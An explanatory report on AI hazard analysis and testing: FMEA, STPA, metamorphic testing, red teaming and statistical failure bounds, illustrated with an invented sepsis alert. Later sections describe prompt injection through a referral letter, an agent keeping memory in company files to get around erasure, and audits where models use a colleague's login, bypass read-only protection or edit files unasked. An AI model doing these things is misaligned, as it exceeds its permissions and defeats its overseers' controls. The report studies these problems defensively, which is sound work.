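An FMEA of the invented sepsis alert starts with a list of what the system has to do: fetch the data, calculate the score, show the alert, and so on. For each step, the analysts write down the ways it could go wrong, which are its *failure modes*. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, describe the scoring that follows, on scales from the car industry. The analysts describe the effect of each failure and score its severity from 1 to 10. They name a cause and score how likely it is to occur. Then they list the existing controls and score how likely these are to reveal the failure. The detection scale runs backwards, so 1 means that the hospital will almost certainly notice and 10 means that it almost certainly will not. The product of the three scores is the *risk priority number*:

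RPN = severity × occurrence × detection

| Step | Failure mode | Effect | Cause | Existing control | Scores | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch laboratory results | New lactate results arrive hours late | A patient with sepsis gets a low score and no alert | Results wait in a queue at the laboratory | Staff may notice the delay | 9 × 4 × 7 | 252 |
| Calculate the score | Patients with short medical records get scores that are too low | The same, mostly for people without a regular doctor | The model treats an unrecorded illness as no illness | A yearly report on the share of all cases caught | 9 × 6 × 8 | 432 |
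| Show the alert | The alert repeats for patients already on antibiotics | The nurse loses time | Treatment does not switch off the alert | Nurses complain | 4 × 5 × 5 | 100 |

The late results have a severity of 9 because untreated sepsis can kill. They have a detection score of 7 because the model keeps using the previous lactate value, which looks like any other number. Engineers could add a freshness check that warns the nurse whenever a blood sample is more than two hours old and has no result. This cuts the detection score to 2 and the RPN to 9 × 4 × 2 = 72. The queue still forms as often, and a missed patient is just as ill, so the improvement depends entirely on someone responding to the warning.

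The failure with the highest RPN in the table is also a fairness problem, because people who have recently moved to the country, or who cannot afford regular visits to a doctor, tend to have short records. The average in the yearly report hides this failure, but a breakdown by length of record would reveal it. The RPN doesn't reflect the unfairness, because it would still be 432 if short records were equally common in every social group. The hospital therefore needs to add a column for who is affected.

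### The trouble with multiplying scores

The scores in an FMEA are *ordinal*, meaning they rank failures but do not measure the distance between them. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but multiplying the scores treats it as twice as bad, which nobody has shown.

This can give a nuisance priority over a failure that can kill. After the freshness check, the late results have an RPN of 72, while the repeated alert has 100. The ranking also depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers for the levels. If the analysts kept all their judgments but numbered the ten levels 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512, instead of 1 to 10, the order would reverse. The late results would score 256 × 8 × 2 = 4,096 and the repeated alert 8 × 16 × 16 = 2,048.

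In 2019, the US and German car industry associations AIAG and VDA replaced the RPN in their joint FMEA handbook with *action priority*. A team looks up its three scores in a table to find a rating of high, medium or low. The table gives most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. If the rating is high, the team must improve its controls or record why the existing ones are good enough. The late results rate high in this table both before and after the freshness check, while the repeated alert rates low. The hospital would therefore also have to look for a way to shorten the queue, or explain why it had not.

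Action priority avoids the false arithmetic, but it still relies on scores that people choose, and two teams may well choose differently.

### FMEA for the development process

FMEA can also cover the process that produces a model. *Introducing the ML FMEA* (Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, 2025) adapts a form that manufacturers use to find weaknesses in a production process, replacing steps such as welding a door with steps such as training a model. It divides machine learning development into eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback after release. Most of the team work for Torc Robotics, which develops driverless vehicles.

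Their template already lists failures, causes and remedies for each step, and a development team adds its own scores. These are four of the entries, slightly simplified:

| Step | Possible failure | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Request data | The request takes so long that the data are out of date | Specify the season, place and conditions the data must come from |
| Validate the model | The test data derive from the training data and give false confidence | Collect an independent set |
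| Deploy the model | Nobody can undo a bad update | Keep a way to return to an earlier version |
| Analyse feedback | Performance declines without anyone noticing | Monitor the data for changes and set limits for safety indicators |

A list like this is useful because it makes a team consider steps that a test of the finished model would skip. However, not every suggested remedy addresses its failure. For delays in importing data, Schmitt and colleagues suggest checks of integrity, accuracy and completeness. A lactate value from yesterday could pass all three, so the hospital would still have to think of checking the data's age on its own. The paper also leaves a completed analysis of a real product to future work, so it provides no evidence that teams that use the template release safer models.

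### Accidents in which nothing breaks

FMEA works best when accidents begin with a part or step that fails. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, describe accidents that began without such a failure. In their account of the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, the spacecraft's legs unfolded during the descent and set off false signals in the sensors meant to detect the ground. Engineers expected such signals, but nobody had put them in the software's requirements. The software responded as designed and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

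A less serious example happened on Washington State's car ferries. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off. The ferries' motion therefore triggered the devices in cars parked on board. Although the devices and the ferries had both worked correctly, the ferries could not unload until enough tow trucks arrived.

STPA therefore treats safety as a control problem. A *controller* is anyone or anything that makes decisions, such as a doctor, a committee or a program. It issues *control actions* and gets *feedback* about their effects. It also has a *process model*, a picture of the current situation that can be wrong. In teaching slides, Thomas (2024) gives the example of a computer that disables a spacecraft's thruster in mid-air because its process model is wrong about where the spacecraft is.

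Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. But they developed the method themselves, and their handbook refers readers to presentations at STPA workshops for evidence.

### The nurse, the doctor and the alert

The first step of an STPA is to agree on the *losses*, the outcomes that the people concerned find unacceptable. The hospital might choose three:

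- L1: A patient dies or suffers lasting injury.
- L2: Staff lose time that other patients need.
- L3: One group of patients gets worse care than another without good reason.

The method allows any loss people care about, so the analysis includes fairness from the start, as L3. The analysts then name the hazards that could cause these losses. The main one is still that a patient has untreated sepsis and nobody is watching them, which can lead to L1 and, if it happens more often in one group, to L3. The analysts restate this hazard as a safety constraint that someone must always be watching a patient with untreated sepsis.

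Next, the analysts draw the control structure, with the most powerful controllers at the top. A hospital committee sets the alert threshold and the number of nurses. The software alerts the nurse, the nurse calls the doctor, and the doctor orders treatment. Feedback should travel up the structure, from the patient's pulse and blood tests to the committee's figures on how many alerts were correct.

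The software's place in this drawing depends on the hospital's rules, as Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) noticed in *From Silos to Systems* when they analysed a sepsis warning for premature babies. The warning is only feedback if doctors may ignore it, but the software controls the doctors if they must act on it. A hospital can therefore change the software's role by requiring doctors to act on the warning, without changing any code.

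The analysts then ask how each control action could be unsafe. Thomas (2013) lists four possibilities: a command that safety requires is not given, an unsafe command is given, a command comes too early or too late, or a command stops too soon or lasts too long.

| | The software shows an alert | The nurse calls the doctor | The doctor orders antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | A patient with sepsis gets no alert | The nurse dismisses a correct alert | The doctor waits, and the patient goes untreated |
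| Given when unsafe | False alarms keep the nurse from a sicker patient | The call takes the doctor away from an emergency | The patient is allergic to the drug |
| Too early or too late | The alert appears after organs have begun to fail | The nurse calls three hours after the alert | The patient gets the drug before the blood cultures, which may then miss the infection |
| Too short or too long | The alert disappears before anyone reads it | Does not apply | The treatment ends too soon |

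The last step is to write *loss scenarios*, which explain how an unsafe control action could come about. In the scenario where the nurse calls three hours late, two in three alerts are false, so she assumes in her process model that this one is probably false too. The alert shows a score but no reason for it. An ambulance is arriving, and the doctor gets no signal that an alert is waiting. The committee never hears which alerts were correct, so it has no reason to review the threshold.

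Engineers can turn each scenario into a requirement. For example, an alert could go to a second nurse if nobody opens it within ten minutes, and the committee could get a monthly count of false alarms and late responses. An FMEA can also include the nurse, but the analyst might easily write "nurse does not respond", list human error as the cause and propose more training, which would leave everything else about her night shift unchanged.

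### The Uber crash

The fatal Uber crash in Arizona in 2018 also had causes that no list of broken parts would contain. The National Transportation Safety Board examined the test car's brakes, lights, suspension, electrical system, wheels and tyres, and found no defect that could have affected how the car performed, according to its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The sensors had also detected the pedestrian in time.

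| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone, which is streaming a television show |
| 5.6 | The system detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle, later also as an unknown object and a cyclist |
| 1.2 | The system determines that a collision is imminent, too late to avoid it within its braking limits |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
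| 0.02 | The operator begins to steer |
| 0 | The car hits the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour |

The car had been travelling at 45 miles per hour and was slowing for a planned right turn, not for the pedestrian. Braking in the last 1.2 seconds could still have made the impact less severe, but Uber's design ruled out emergency braking for that purpose and left it to the operator to step in.

Volvo, the car's manufacturer, had equipped it with collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Uber switched both off during tests of its own driving system and did not fully replace them. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber also cut back from two operators to one less than five months before the crash, and that the unit running the tests had no separate safety division or formal safety plan. In STPA, each of these decisions by people at Uber counts as a control action that can be unsafe.

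A careful FMEA might have included the failure mode "the system misclassifies a pedestrian". But the team would probably have listed the operator as the control and given the failure a reassuring detection score. The same operator could then have been listed as the control in many rows, each of which looked acceptable on its own. In an STPA, analysts treat the operator as a controller who may act too late, so they have to ask why that might happen. The NTSB's explanation was automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that usually works, which Uber had not developed effective ways to counter.

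The NTSB still named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. It also mentioned the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight of such tests. After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator, began monitoring operators' attention in real time and kept Volvo's safety systems on. It also improved the model and told investigators that the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact.

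The case shows what kinds of causes a hazard analysis has to cover, but it can't prove that an STPA in 2017 would have found them, because it is much easier to ask the right questions about a crash after investigators have explained it.

### What the methods found in AI products

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues applied both methods to a text-to-image model, which draws pictures from written descriptions. They held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed eight people who build or evaluate such models. They then analysed three parts of the product's life, spending 10 to 12 hours on each analysis.

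| Part analysed | Failure modes found with FMEA | Unsafe control actions found with STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the model with filters for prompts and images | 14 | 16 |
| A film-maker's use of the product | 11 | 9 |

Twelve of the 22 failure modes in the training data had clear social or ethical consequences, although the researchers had not altered the methods to look for such consequences. In one, a filter that removes non-English text might also remove new English words, many of which come from marginalised groups, and the product would then serve artists from those groups badly. Both methods found this problem, but only STPA found problems between teams, such as one team sending its filtering requirements to another too late to be useful.

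The counts don't show which method is better. The same researcher led both analyses, so ideas from one could easily have carried over to the other. Rismani and colleagues did not test how many of the listed failures occur in practice. They call the work a proof of concept and say none of them had ten years of experience in safety engineering.

In a 2024 study, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon tried STPA on three kinds of AI: the sepsis warning for premature babies in the Netherlands, an insulin pump in Canada that learns each patient's dose, and image generators for storyboards. The basic steps needed few changes, but the researchers found the usual lists of losses too narrow for AI. They recommend drawing on published catalogues of social harms and consulting affected communities. They used their experience to write PHASE, a guideline for people with no training in system safety.

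Many of the unsafe control actions they found were malfunctions, such as a false alarm or a pump that releases too little insulin. Others were poor design decisions. In the Dutch project, for example, the data team could choose input variables that already reflect a doctor's suspicion of sepsis. Critics found the same weakness in the first version of Epic's model, which used antibiotic orders as an input. Still others came from poor communication. In all three cases, a common scenario was that the people who trained a model had no way to report problems to the people who had collected its data.

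STPA cannot reveal flaws in what a model has learned, because its control diagram can include only what somebody controls. Developers control the training data and the model's architecture, but not what the model learns from them. In the hospital, an STPA might produce a requirement to test the alert on patients with slow pulses, but it could not show that the formula relies too heavily on pulse.

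Researchers have since applied STPA to the most advanced models. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) analyses a plan for stopping an AI agent from leaking a company's code, and concludes that the method can identify causes that an unstructured discussion may miss. In one example, the company erases the agent's memory between tasks, but the agent has stored information in the company's files and can read it later. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) provides prompts that link each part of a control loop to problems typical of AI, but it covers only a simple loop, not systems with several agents.

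Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, studied a coding agent used inside a company that develops AI models. They set FMEA aside because it catalogues failures of individual components and is less suited to risks that arise between them. One unsafe control action they identified using STPA is a command to stop the agent that comes after the agent has done damage. The safety team might have recognised the danger in time but needed several approvals, or the warning might have been stuck in a queue, and testing the model would not reveal either delay.

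They combined STPA with two related methods. With one, they searched a company's published safety policies for gaps and found that the policies named someone who could expand an agent's use before an audit, but nobody who could restrict it. With the other, they looked for ways that normal work gradually weakens a safeguard. For instance, a reviewer who reads the agent's explanation alongside its code may end up checking whether the two match instead of judging the code independently.

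These findings describe a typical company reconstructed from public documents, and may not be true of any real one. Carlucci and colleagues also declined to score or rank the hazards, because there are no public data on how often such events occur and any numbers would have looked more precise than they were. The same objection applies to an FMEA of a new AI product when the occurrence scores are guesses.

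### Language models as assistants

An STPA can produce hundreds of combinations of commands, circumstances and causes, and Mylius suggests that language models could do part of this work. Carlucci and colleagues had one language model propose loss scenarios for every unsafe control action and another sort the proposals into types, then reviewed the results themselves. They warn that using models this way can influence which scenarios people consider and does not guarantee a complete list. They did not compare the model's scenarios with a list people wrote without one.

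In the hospital, a language model could quickly list twenty reasons a nurse might call the doctor late, and a nurse could cross out the impossible ones. The model would be less useful for finding causes that nobody has written down, such as a shared telephone that is often missing at night, so someone would have to ask the night staff about those.

### Choosing a method

FMEA suits a process with known steps, such as the hospital's data pipeline, and people who know that process in detail can do it themselves. It also ranks the possible failures, which helps when they can't fix everything at once. STPA suits products in which people and software share decisions, and it needs analysts who understand how the teams and models interact. STPA does not estimate how likely each problem is.

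Rismani, Shelby and colleagues recommend starting STPA earlier, because it is usually harder to change who controls what than to replace a component. The hospital could do an STPA before it buys the alert, while it can still decide who receives the messages and how many nurses are on duty. It could do an FMEA of the pipeline once engineers know how the laboratory's data will arrive. The hospital needs to update both documents after every major change or near miss.

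Listing possible failures can take little work. Mylius cites a trial at Google in which two engineers spent five months, part-time, applying STPA to the reliability of a service. Google concluded that finding the defects earlier "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents." This is the company's own estimate of what might have happened, but avoiding even one incident could justify the effort.

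Both methods depend on an accurate description of the system. If the hospital's analysts leave the laboratory out of their diagram, they will not ask what happens when the laboratory changes a code or a unit of measurement. They can reduce this risk by having laboratory staff, nurses and doctors check the diagram, but some failures will involve connections that none of these people know about.

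## How can testing find failures nobody listed?

Testing finds unlisted failures by putting an AI system in many situations that nobody chose individually. A person or a program has to produce these situations and then decide whether the system handled them correctly. Deciding is often harder. The invented hospital could easily make up 10,000 patient records to test its sepsis alert, but no doctor could say whether a made-up patient should score 48 or 61. Software engineers call this the *oracle problem*, where an oracle is any source of the correct answer.

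### Tests without an answer key

*Metamorphic testing*, which dates from 1998, gets around the problem by comparing outputs with each other. A program that squares numbers must give the same result for 7 and −7, and a tester can check this without knowing that the result is 49. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write such a rule, called a *metamorphic relation*, in the form

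R_in(x₁, x₂) ⇒ R_out(f(x₁), f(x₂))

Here f is the system, x₁ is an original input and x₂ is usually an altered copy of it. If the relation R_in holds between the inputs, the relation R_out must hold between the outputs.

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, built on this idea in CheckList, a method for testing language software. It has three types of test:

- A minimum functionality test uses simple cases with an obvious answer. Testers can produce hundreds of them by filling the gaps in a template.
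- An invariance test makes a change that should not matter, such as replacing one city's name with another in a complaint about an airline.
- A directional test makes a change that should push the output one way. If the tester adds an insult to the complaint, its rating should not become more positive.

Ribeiro and colleagues used CheckList to test products from Microsoft, Google and Amazon that classified text as positive or negative. Swapping place names changed the classification in 7 to 21 percent of cases. All three products failed at least 90 percent of the time on sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't". Those products are long out of date, but testers still use the same types of test.

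### One lactate value in two units

The hospital can use an invariance test to look for the fault that ruined System C when the laboratory changed its units. A tester takes a stored record with a lactate value of 36 milligrams per decilitre. She makes a copy with 4 millimoles per litre, which is the same amount of lactate, and sends both records through the whole system. The scores must match, apart from a small allowance for rounding:

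|f(36 mg/dL) − f(4 mmol/L)| ≤ 1

Suppose the original scores 72 and the copy 49. At least one score is wrong, whether or not the patient has sepsis, and with a threshold of 60 the copy would not trigger an alert. The likely cause is that the pipeline ignored the unit and passed only the number 4 to the model. The tester has to change the record before it reaches the pipeline, because if she typed 4 directly into a model built for milligrams per decilitre, a lower score would be correct.

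Each substance needs its own test because the conversion factors differ. Between the same two units, the factor is 18 for glucose but about 11.3 for creatinine, according to *An automated data cleaning method for Electronic Health Records*. Unit problems are common enough to justify the effort. *Harmonizing Logical Observation Identifiers Names and Codes (LOINC) Codes and Units* cites findings that missing or inconsistent units affect as much as 14 percent of laboratory records in some systems. These problems can also go unnoticed while quality control data look normal. *24-hour urinary total protein quantitative detection for pregnant women* describes a case in which this happened after a unit conversion failed in a hospital laboratory, and staff didn't recognise that a patient's result might be wrong until a week later.

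An alert that ignored lactate altogether would pass the unit test, because its score would be the same for both records. So the hospital also needs tests in which the output must change. *Metamorphic Evidence as a Runtime Reliability Signal for Small Language Models* calls the two kinds "must-hold" and "must-change", and notes that must-hold tests alone miss a model that ignores a changed condition and repeats a memorised answer. For the alert, the tester could raise lactate from a normal to a dangerous value and require a higher score.

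### Swapping a patient's ethnicity

The tester can check for one kind of unfairness in the same way, by changing the ethnicity in a record and leaving everything else alone:

|f(x, A = 0) − f(x, A = 1)| ≤ ε

Here A is the recorded ethnicity, x is the rest of the record and ε is the largest difference the tester will accept. *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models* (Wu, E and Chen, 2026) lists this relation among 12 for intensive care models. The paper treats demographic fairness testing as a special case of metamorphic testing, so an engineer can run fairness tests alongside unit tests.

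Passing the test shows only that the ethnicity field has little or no effect on the score. An alert that never reads this field passes automatically. The biased patient-selection software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied did not use race as an input, so it would have passed too. A sepsis alert could also pass while scoring patients with short medical records too low, even if short records are more common in one ethnic group, because changing the ethnicity in a record does not change its length. To find this fault, the hospital has to compare how many real cases the alert misses in each group.

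Failing the test does not prove unfairness either. Wu and colleagues ran a pilot on three simple heart disease models with 61 test patients. Changing the recorded sex altered the prediction by more than the allowed amount for 28 to 87 percent of patients, depending on the model. But men and women of the same age differ in their risk of heart disease, so there may be a good medical reason for a model to use sex. Someone with medical knowledge has to decide whether the relation is right, and clinicians had not yet reviewed the relations in this pilot.

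### False alarms and missed errors

The pilot also shows that testers can easily misread a broken relation. All three models ranked patients well, with AUCs between 0.85 and 0.90. But when the researchers increased a warning sign on the heart's electrical trace, the predicted risk fell for 77 to 87 percent of patients. The models may have learned a false association, but reversed labels in the dataset would produce the same pattern, so a tester should rule out reversed labels first.

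In a second experiment, Wu and colleagues reversed the sign of every blood pressure reading and retrained the models. AUC changed by at most 0.007. The reported rate of broken relations changed a lot, but only because a filter for impossible values had excluded all 61 patients. A simple check for negative blood pressures would have found the same fault.

Cho and colleagues ran a much larger set of tests, 561,267 in all, based on 36 relations. They tested three language models that are now old, including a 2023 version of GPT-4. On average, the models broke the relation in 18 percent of the tests. The researchers checked 967 of these violations by hand and judged 62 percent to be real errors. The test itself had caused many of the others. In one, a program that was supposed to add a spelling mistake turned "capital" into "apitpul", which a person might not understand either.

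The tests also missed many errors. In about 27 percent of all tests, the model's original answer was wrong but the relation still held, often because the model made a similar mistake both times. In another 11 percent, the original answer was right but the relation failed, so the altered copy probably exposed an error that an ordinary test with an answer key would have missed.

A broken relation does not show where the fault is. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) contrasts this with ordinary software, where a failed test points to a place in the code. Developers can still correct a model's output without finding the fault. *From Principles to Practice* tested a satellite-image model on 5,000 pairs of inputs and found that it broke a relation about vegetation 47.2 percent of the time, although it scored well on the standard accuracy measure. Part of the remedy was a rule that corrects the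 output so that it always obeys the relation, but the model still has whatever weakness the test exposed.

### Corrupted and shifted inputs

A corruption test damages inputs on purpose and measures how much worse the system performs, usually on cases with known answers. The hospital could test the alert on the records of 200 past patients with sepsis. Suppose the alert catches 160 of them with the original records, 154 when every temperature is 0.3 degrees too low, and 90 when lactate is missing. The hospital would then know that a warning about missing lactate results matters more than better thermometers.

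When testers choose how to damage the input, they are guessing what will go wrong. In tests by Cho and colleagues, typing mistakes broke the relation 21 percent of the time, and errors typical of scanned text broke it 15 percent of the time. The second figure matters more for a company that processes scanned letters.

Testers can also use differences already present in their data. *Toward universal representations of the living* recommends leaving a whole hospital, type of device or period out of the training data and measuring how much performance drops on the data left out. This can reveal failures caused by changes that nobody would have thought to simulate, but only if those changes occur in the data left out.

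### Searching for weak subgroups

A program can also search existing test results for groups of cases with unusually high error rates. It groups the cases by each recorded attribute and by combinations of attributes, then calculates the miss rate for each group. In the hospital, it might find that the alert misses half of the septic patients who take beta-blockers, even if nobody had suspected these drugs.

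A program that checks enough groups will always find some that look bad by chance. With 20 yes-or-no attributes, there are 760 groups defined by two attributes, such as diabetic patients over 70. Suppose the alert works equally well for all of them, and the program flags a group whenever chance alone would produce such a poor result less than 5 percent of the time. It will still flag about 38 groups. The hospital should therefore search for suspicious groups in one half of its records and check them in the other half.

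The search is limited to what the data contain. If the records do not list patients' drugs, the program cannot identify those on beta-blockers. Images often have few recorded attributes, so a program may instead group them by the numbers the model computes internally and look for clusters with many errors. A person then has to work out what the images in a cluster have in common, as the radiologist did with the missing chest drains.

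### Simulating rare situations

Some dangerous situations are so rare that stored records may not contain any examples. A company that develops driverless cars can simulate these situations. For example, an engineer describes a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across a dark road, and a program runs thousands of variants with different car speeds, distances and lighting. The car fails if it hits the pedestrian or passes too close. The program can also make small changes to the variants in which the car came nearest to a collision, which usually finds failures faster than random variation.

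The hospital could replay the data from a past night but withhold all lactate results for two hours, to see whether the system warns anyone. The replay would not show whether a nurse would notice the warning while an ambulance was arriving, so the hospital would also need a drill with real staff. A simulation of the Uber test car's software could have revealed its trouble classifying the pedestrian, but not that the operator would be looking at her phone.

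A simulator includes only what its builders thought important. Simulated rain may not obscure a camera's view the way real rain does, so a car that handles the simulation may still fail in real rain.

### Red teaming

In *red teaming*, people or programs deliberately try to make a system misbehave. A human red team might try to get the hospital's record-summarising assistant to reveal another patient's diagnosis. The testers could ask directly, then pretend to be a doctor, then hide an instruction in a referral letter, using what they learn from each refusal to plan the next attempt. They count an attempt as a success if they reach their goal or the output breaks a written rule. A tester who knows the hospital well may think of tricks that a program would not, but people can read and write only a limited number of conversations.

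Language models can do part of this work. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), language models wrote the test questions, and paid human raters agreed with 90 to 100 percent of the labels. Newer tools automate whole conversations.

### One language model tests another

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes a tool of the same name that uses three models. A person writes a short instruction, for example to find out whether a hospital's agent will close unread sepsis alerts to meet a goal. The *auditor* model turns this into a scenario for the *target*, the model under test. The auditor plays the user and makes up the results of the target's actions, so no real records or messages are involved. If the target refuses, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try something else. A *judge* model then reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on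 qualities such as deception. People look at the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

Anthropic tested 14 models with 111 instructions. Five models took turns as auditor, which produced 555 transcripts per tested model, and the same five served as judges. In one failure, a tested model tried to report its supposed employer for wrongdoing, even though the employer was only pouring clean water into the sea and the scenario described this as harmless.

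The judges were not fully reliable. When Anthropic had a judge score the same transcripts twice in early experiments, the two sets of scores typically correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. GPT-5 also rated models from OpenAI, its developer, as better behaved than the other judges did. Petri has since grown to more than 170 built-in instructions, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*.

Made-up scenarios can look artificial, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) therefore starts from 100 real sessions between people and a coding agent. In each audit, a session is cut off partway and an auditor continues it towards one of three temptations. The 100 sessions, three temptations and three target models gave 900 audits.

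| Temptation | Audits in which the agent gave in, per 100, lowest and highest model |
|---|---|
| Use a colleague's login after its own is rejected | 1 to 6 |
| Get around the protection on a read-only file | 87 to 94 |
| Change files when the user has only asked a question | 6 to 31 |

Each model did worst on a different temptation, so a test with only one scenario would have given a misleading ranking. The high figures for read-only files are ambiguous, because an agent might reasonably mistake the protection for a technical fault. Lim and Neo repeated those audits with a written rule against editing such files. Two models then stopped editing them completely, but Kimi K3 still broke the rule in 13 of 100 audits.

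To check the judge, a person labelled 30 transcripts without seeing its verdicts. For the first two temptations, the person and the judge agreed on all 18 cases that the person could decide. For the third, they agreed on only 7 of 10, and Lim and Neo estimate that the person would confirm just 55 percent of the cases the judge flagged. If that share applied to Kimi K3, its 31 cases would shrink to about 17, though ten transcripts is a very small sample. Lim and Neo attribute the disagreements to the human labels, because the disputed edits changed only comments or documentation and the written criteria counted any edit. They are right about the criteria, but for a user who would not mind an edited comment, the 31 percent is not a rate of harmful mistakes.

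### Which method finds which fault

| Fault in the invented hospital | Method likely to find it | Why other tests can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| The pipeline ignores the unit of a lactate value | Unit test | Stored records all use the old unit |
| The alert misses patients on beta-blockers | Subgroup search | Their scores are equally low in both units |
| Nobody gets a warning when laboratory results stop | Simulation of an outage | A test of the model alone does not include the warning |
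| The assistant obeys instructions hidden in a letter | Red teaming | Ordinary letters contain no such instructions |
| An agent closes unread alerts to meet a target | Automated audit | The fault appears only when the agent has a target and the power to close alerts |

All of these methods rely on human assumptions, because a person chooses the relations, the kinds of damage, the attributes, the simulated world or the instructions for the auditor. They can still add to a list of failures by finding particular cases that the person did not foresee. They work best with a hazard analysis, which can suggest where to search.

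### From found failures to rates

The overall chance that a system fails in use depends on how often each situation occurs:

P(failure) = Σ_s P(s) · P(failure | s)

Here P(s) is the share of real use in which situation s occurs, and P(failure | s) is the chance that the system fails in that situation. A tester learns little about P(s) from a deliberate search, because the tester chose the situations. GPT-5.6 Terra, for example, got around the file protection in 94 of 100 audits, but the audits didn't measure how often real coding sessions require a change to a read-only file. At that failure rate, the system would get around the protection in about 0.09 percent of sessions if one session in 1,000 requires such a change, and in 9.4 percent if one in ten does.

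Even P(failure | s) can be hard to read from a search. In some of Lim and Neo's audits, the agent never came across the colleague's login, so it had no chance to misuse it, and the low rates for that temptation may be too low. Retries have the opposite effect. If a target misbehaves in one attempt out of 100, and the attempts are independent, an auditor that tries 100 times has a 63 percent chance of seeing it happen at least once:

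1 − (1 − 0.01)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Looking only at the worst transcripts distorts the picture further. *AuditBench* (2026) produced about 318 Petri transcripts for each model and kept the 50 with the most concerning and bizarre behaviour. This selection is sensible for an investigator who wants clues, but those 50 cannot show how the model usually behaves.

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that comes closer to measurement. It generates many scenarios for one chosen behaviour and does not rewind conversations. The researchers used it to test 16 models for four behaviours, with 100 conversations in each set. On 40 transcripts, the best judge's scores had a correlation of 0.86 with human scores. But the results depended on which model conducted the conversations. The gap between a model with a deliberately planted quirk and the normal model was almost zero with one interviewer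 model and about six points on the ten-point scale with others. The measured rate also applies only to the tool's own scenarios, which may differ greatly from what real users do.

Finding even a single failure is still valuable, because it proves that the fault exists and gives engineers something to fix. The failure can also become more frequent after the test. For example, a red team might find a sentence that makes the hospital's assistant leak records. Ordinary referral letters may never contain that sentence, but an attacker who learns of it can put it in every letter they send.

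## Can failure rates be predicted before release?

Developers can often forecast the rate of a fairly common failure to within a factor of five, if they test on cases that resemble real use. They are much worse at forecasting rare failures and failures that depend on details their tests do not reproduce. They cannot get a rate from red teaming, so they have to base a forecast on a sample of ordinary use.

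### What a clean test proves

Suppose the invented hospital tests its record-summarising assistant on 100,000 conversations and finds no failures. The true failure rate may still be above zero. If each conversation fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n conversations all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still plausible, statisticians look for the p at which a clean test would happen only 5 percent of the time:

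(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This result is called the *rule of three*. After 100,000 conversations without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.003 percent, or about one in 33,000. If hospitals then use the assistant for ten million conversations a year, the test result is consistent with as many as 300 failures a year.

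Drug companies use the same rule when no patient in a trial has a particular side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that it also applies to subgroups, such as patients of a certain age. In the hospital, if only 2,000 of the test conversations concern patients who speak no English, the bound for them is 0.15 percent, fifty times the overall figure. The bound is an upper limit, so a company that reports 3/n as the frequency of a side effect may make it look more common than it is.

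### 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the US research organisation RAND, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that they are no more deadly than human drivers. They used the exact form of the rule:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

Here C is the desired confidence, 0.95, and R is the chance of driving one mile without a death. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so n is 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

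Measuring the death rate takes even longer than showing that it is below a given limit. To estimate it to within 20 percent, testers would have to observe about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. The developer would also update the software many times in those years, and miles driven with an old version are weaker evidence about a new one.

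Crashes of all kinds are much more common than deaths, so between one and two million miles without a reported crash would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate. Martyn Thomas (2016) added in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, posted to a mailing list for safety engineers, that the cars must drive "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as the human drivers. A million miles driven only on dry motorways would therefore not be enough.

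*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a later post on that list, objects that the RAND calculation ignores everything about a car except its mileage. Nobody builds such a car without first taking many precautions, so the post argues for asking how much the driving adds to the evidence from design and earlier tests. The simple calculation is still useful, according to the post, because it exposes claims of great safety that would be too optimistic even under ideal conditions.

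### When the test differs from use

The rule of three can fail badly when the test cases are not a fair sample of real ones. Suppose the hospital tested its assistant only on typed records, but 2 percent of real records contain scanned letters, and the assistant fails on one in 100 of those. The failure rate in use is then at least

0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002

or 0.02 percent, nearly seven times the supposed upper bound. Testing another million typed records would lower the bound further without revealing the problem.

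The hospital would also have less evidence than it thinks if the 100,000 conversations were 100 questions about each of 1,000 patients. If the assistant fails mainly on certain patients' records, the test is closer to 1,000 independent trials, and the bound rises to 0.3 percent.

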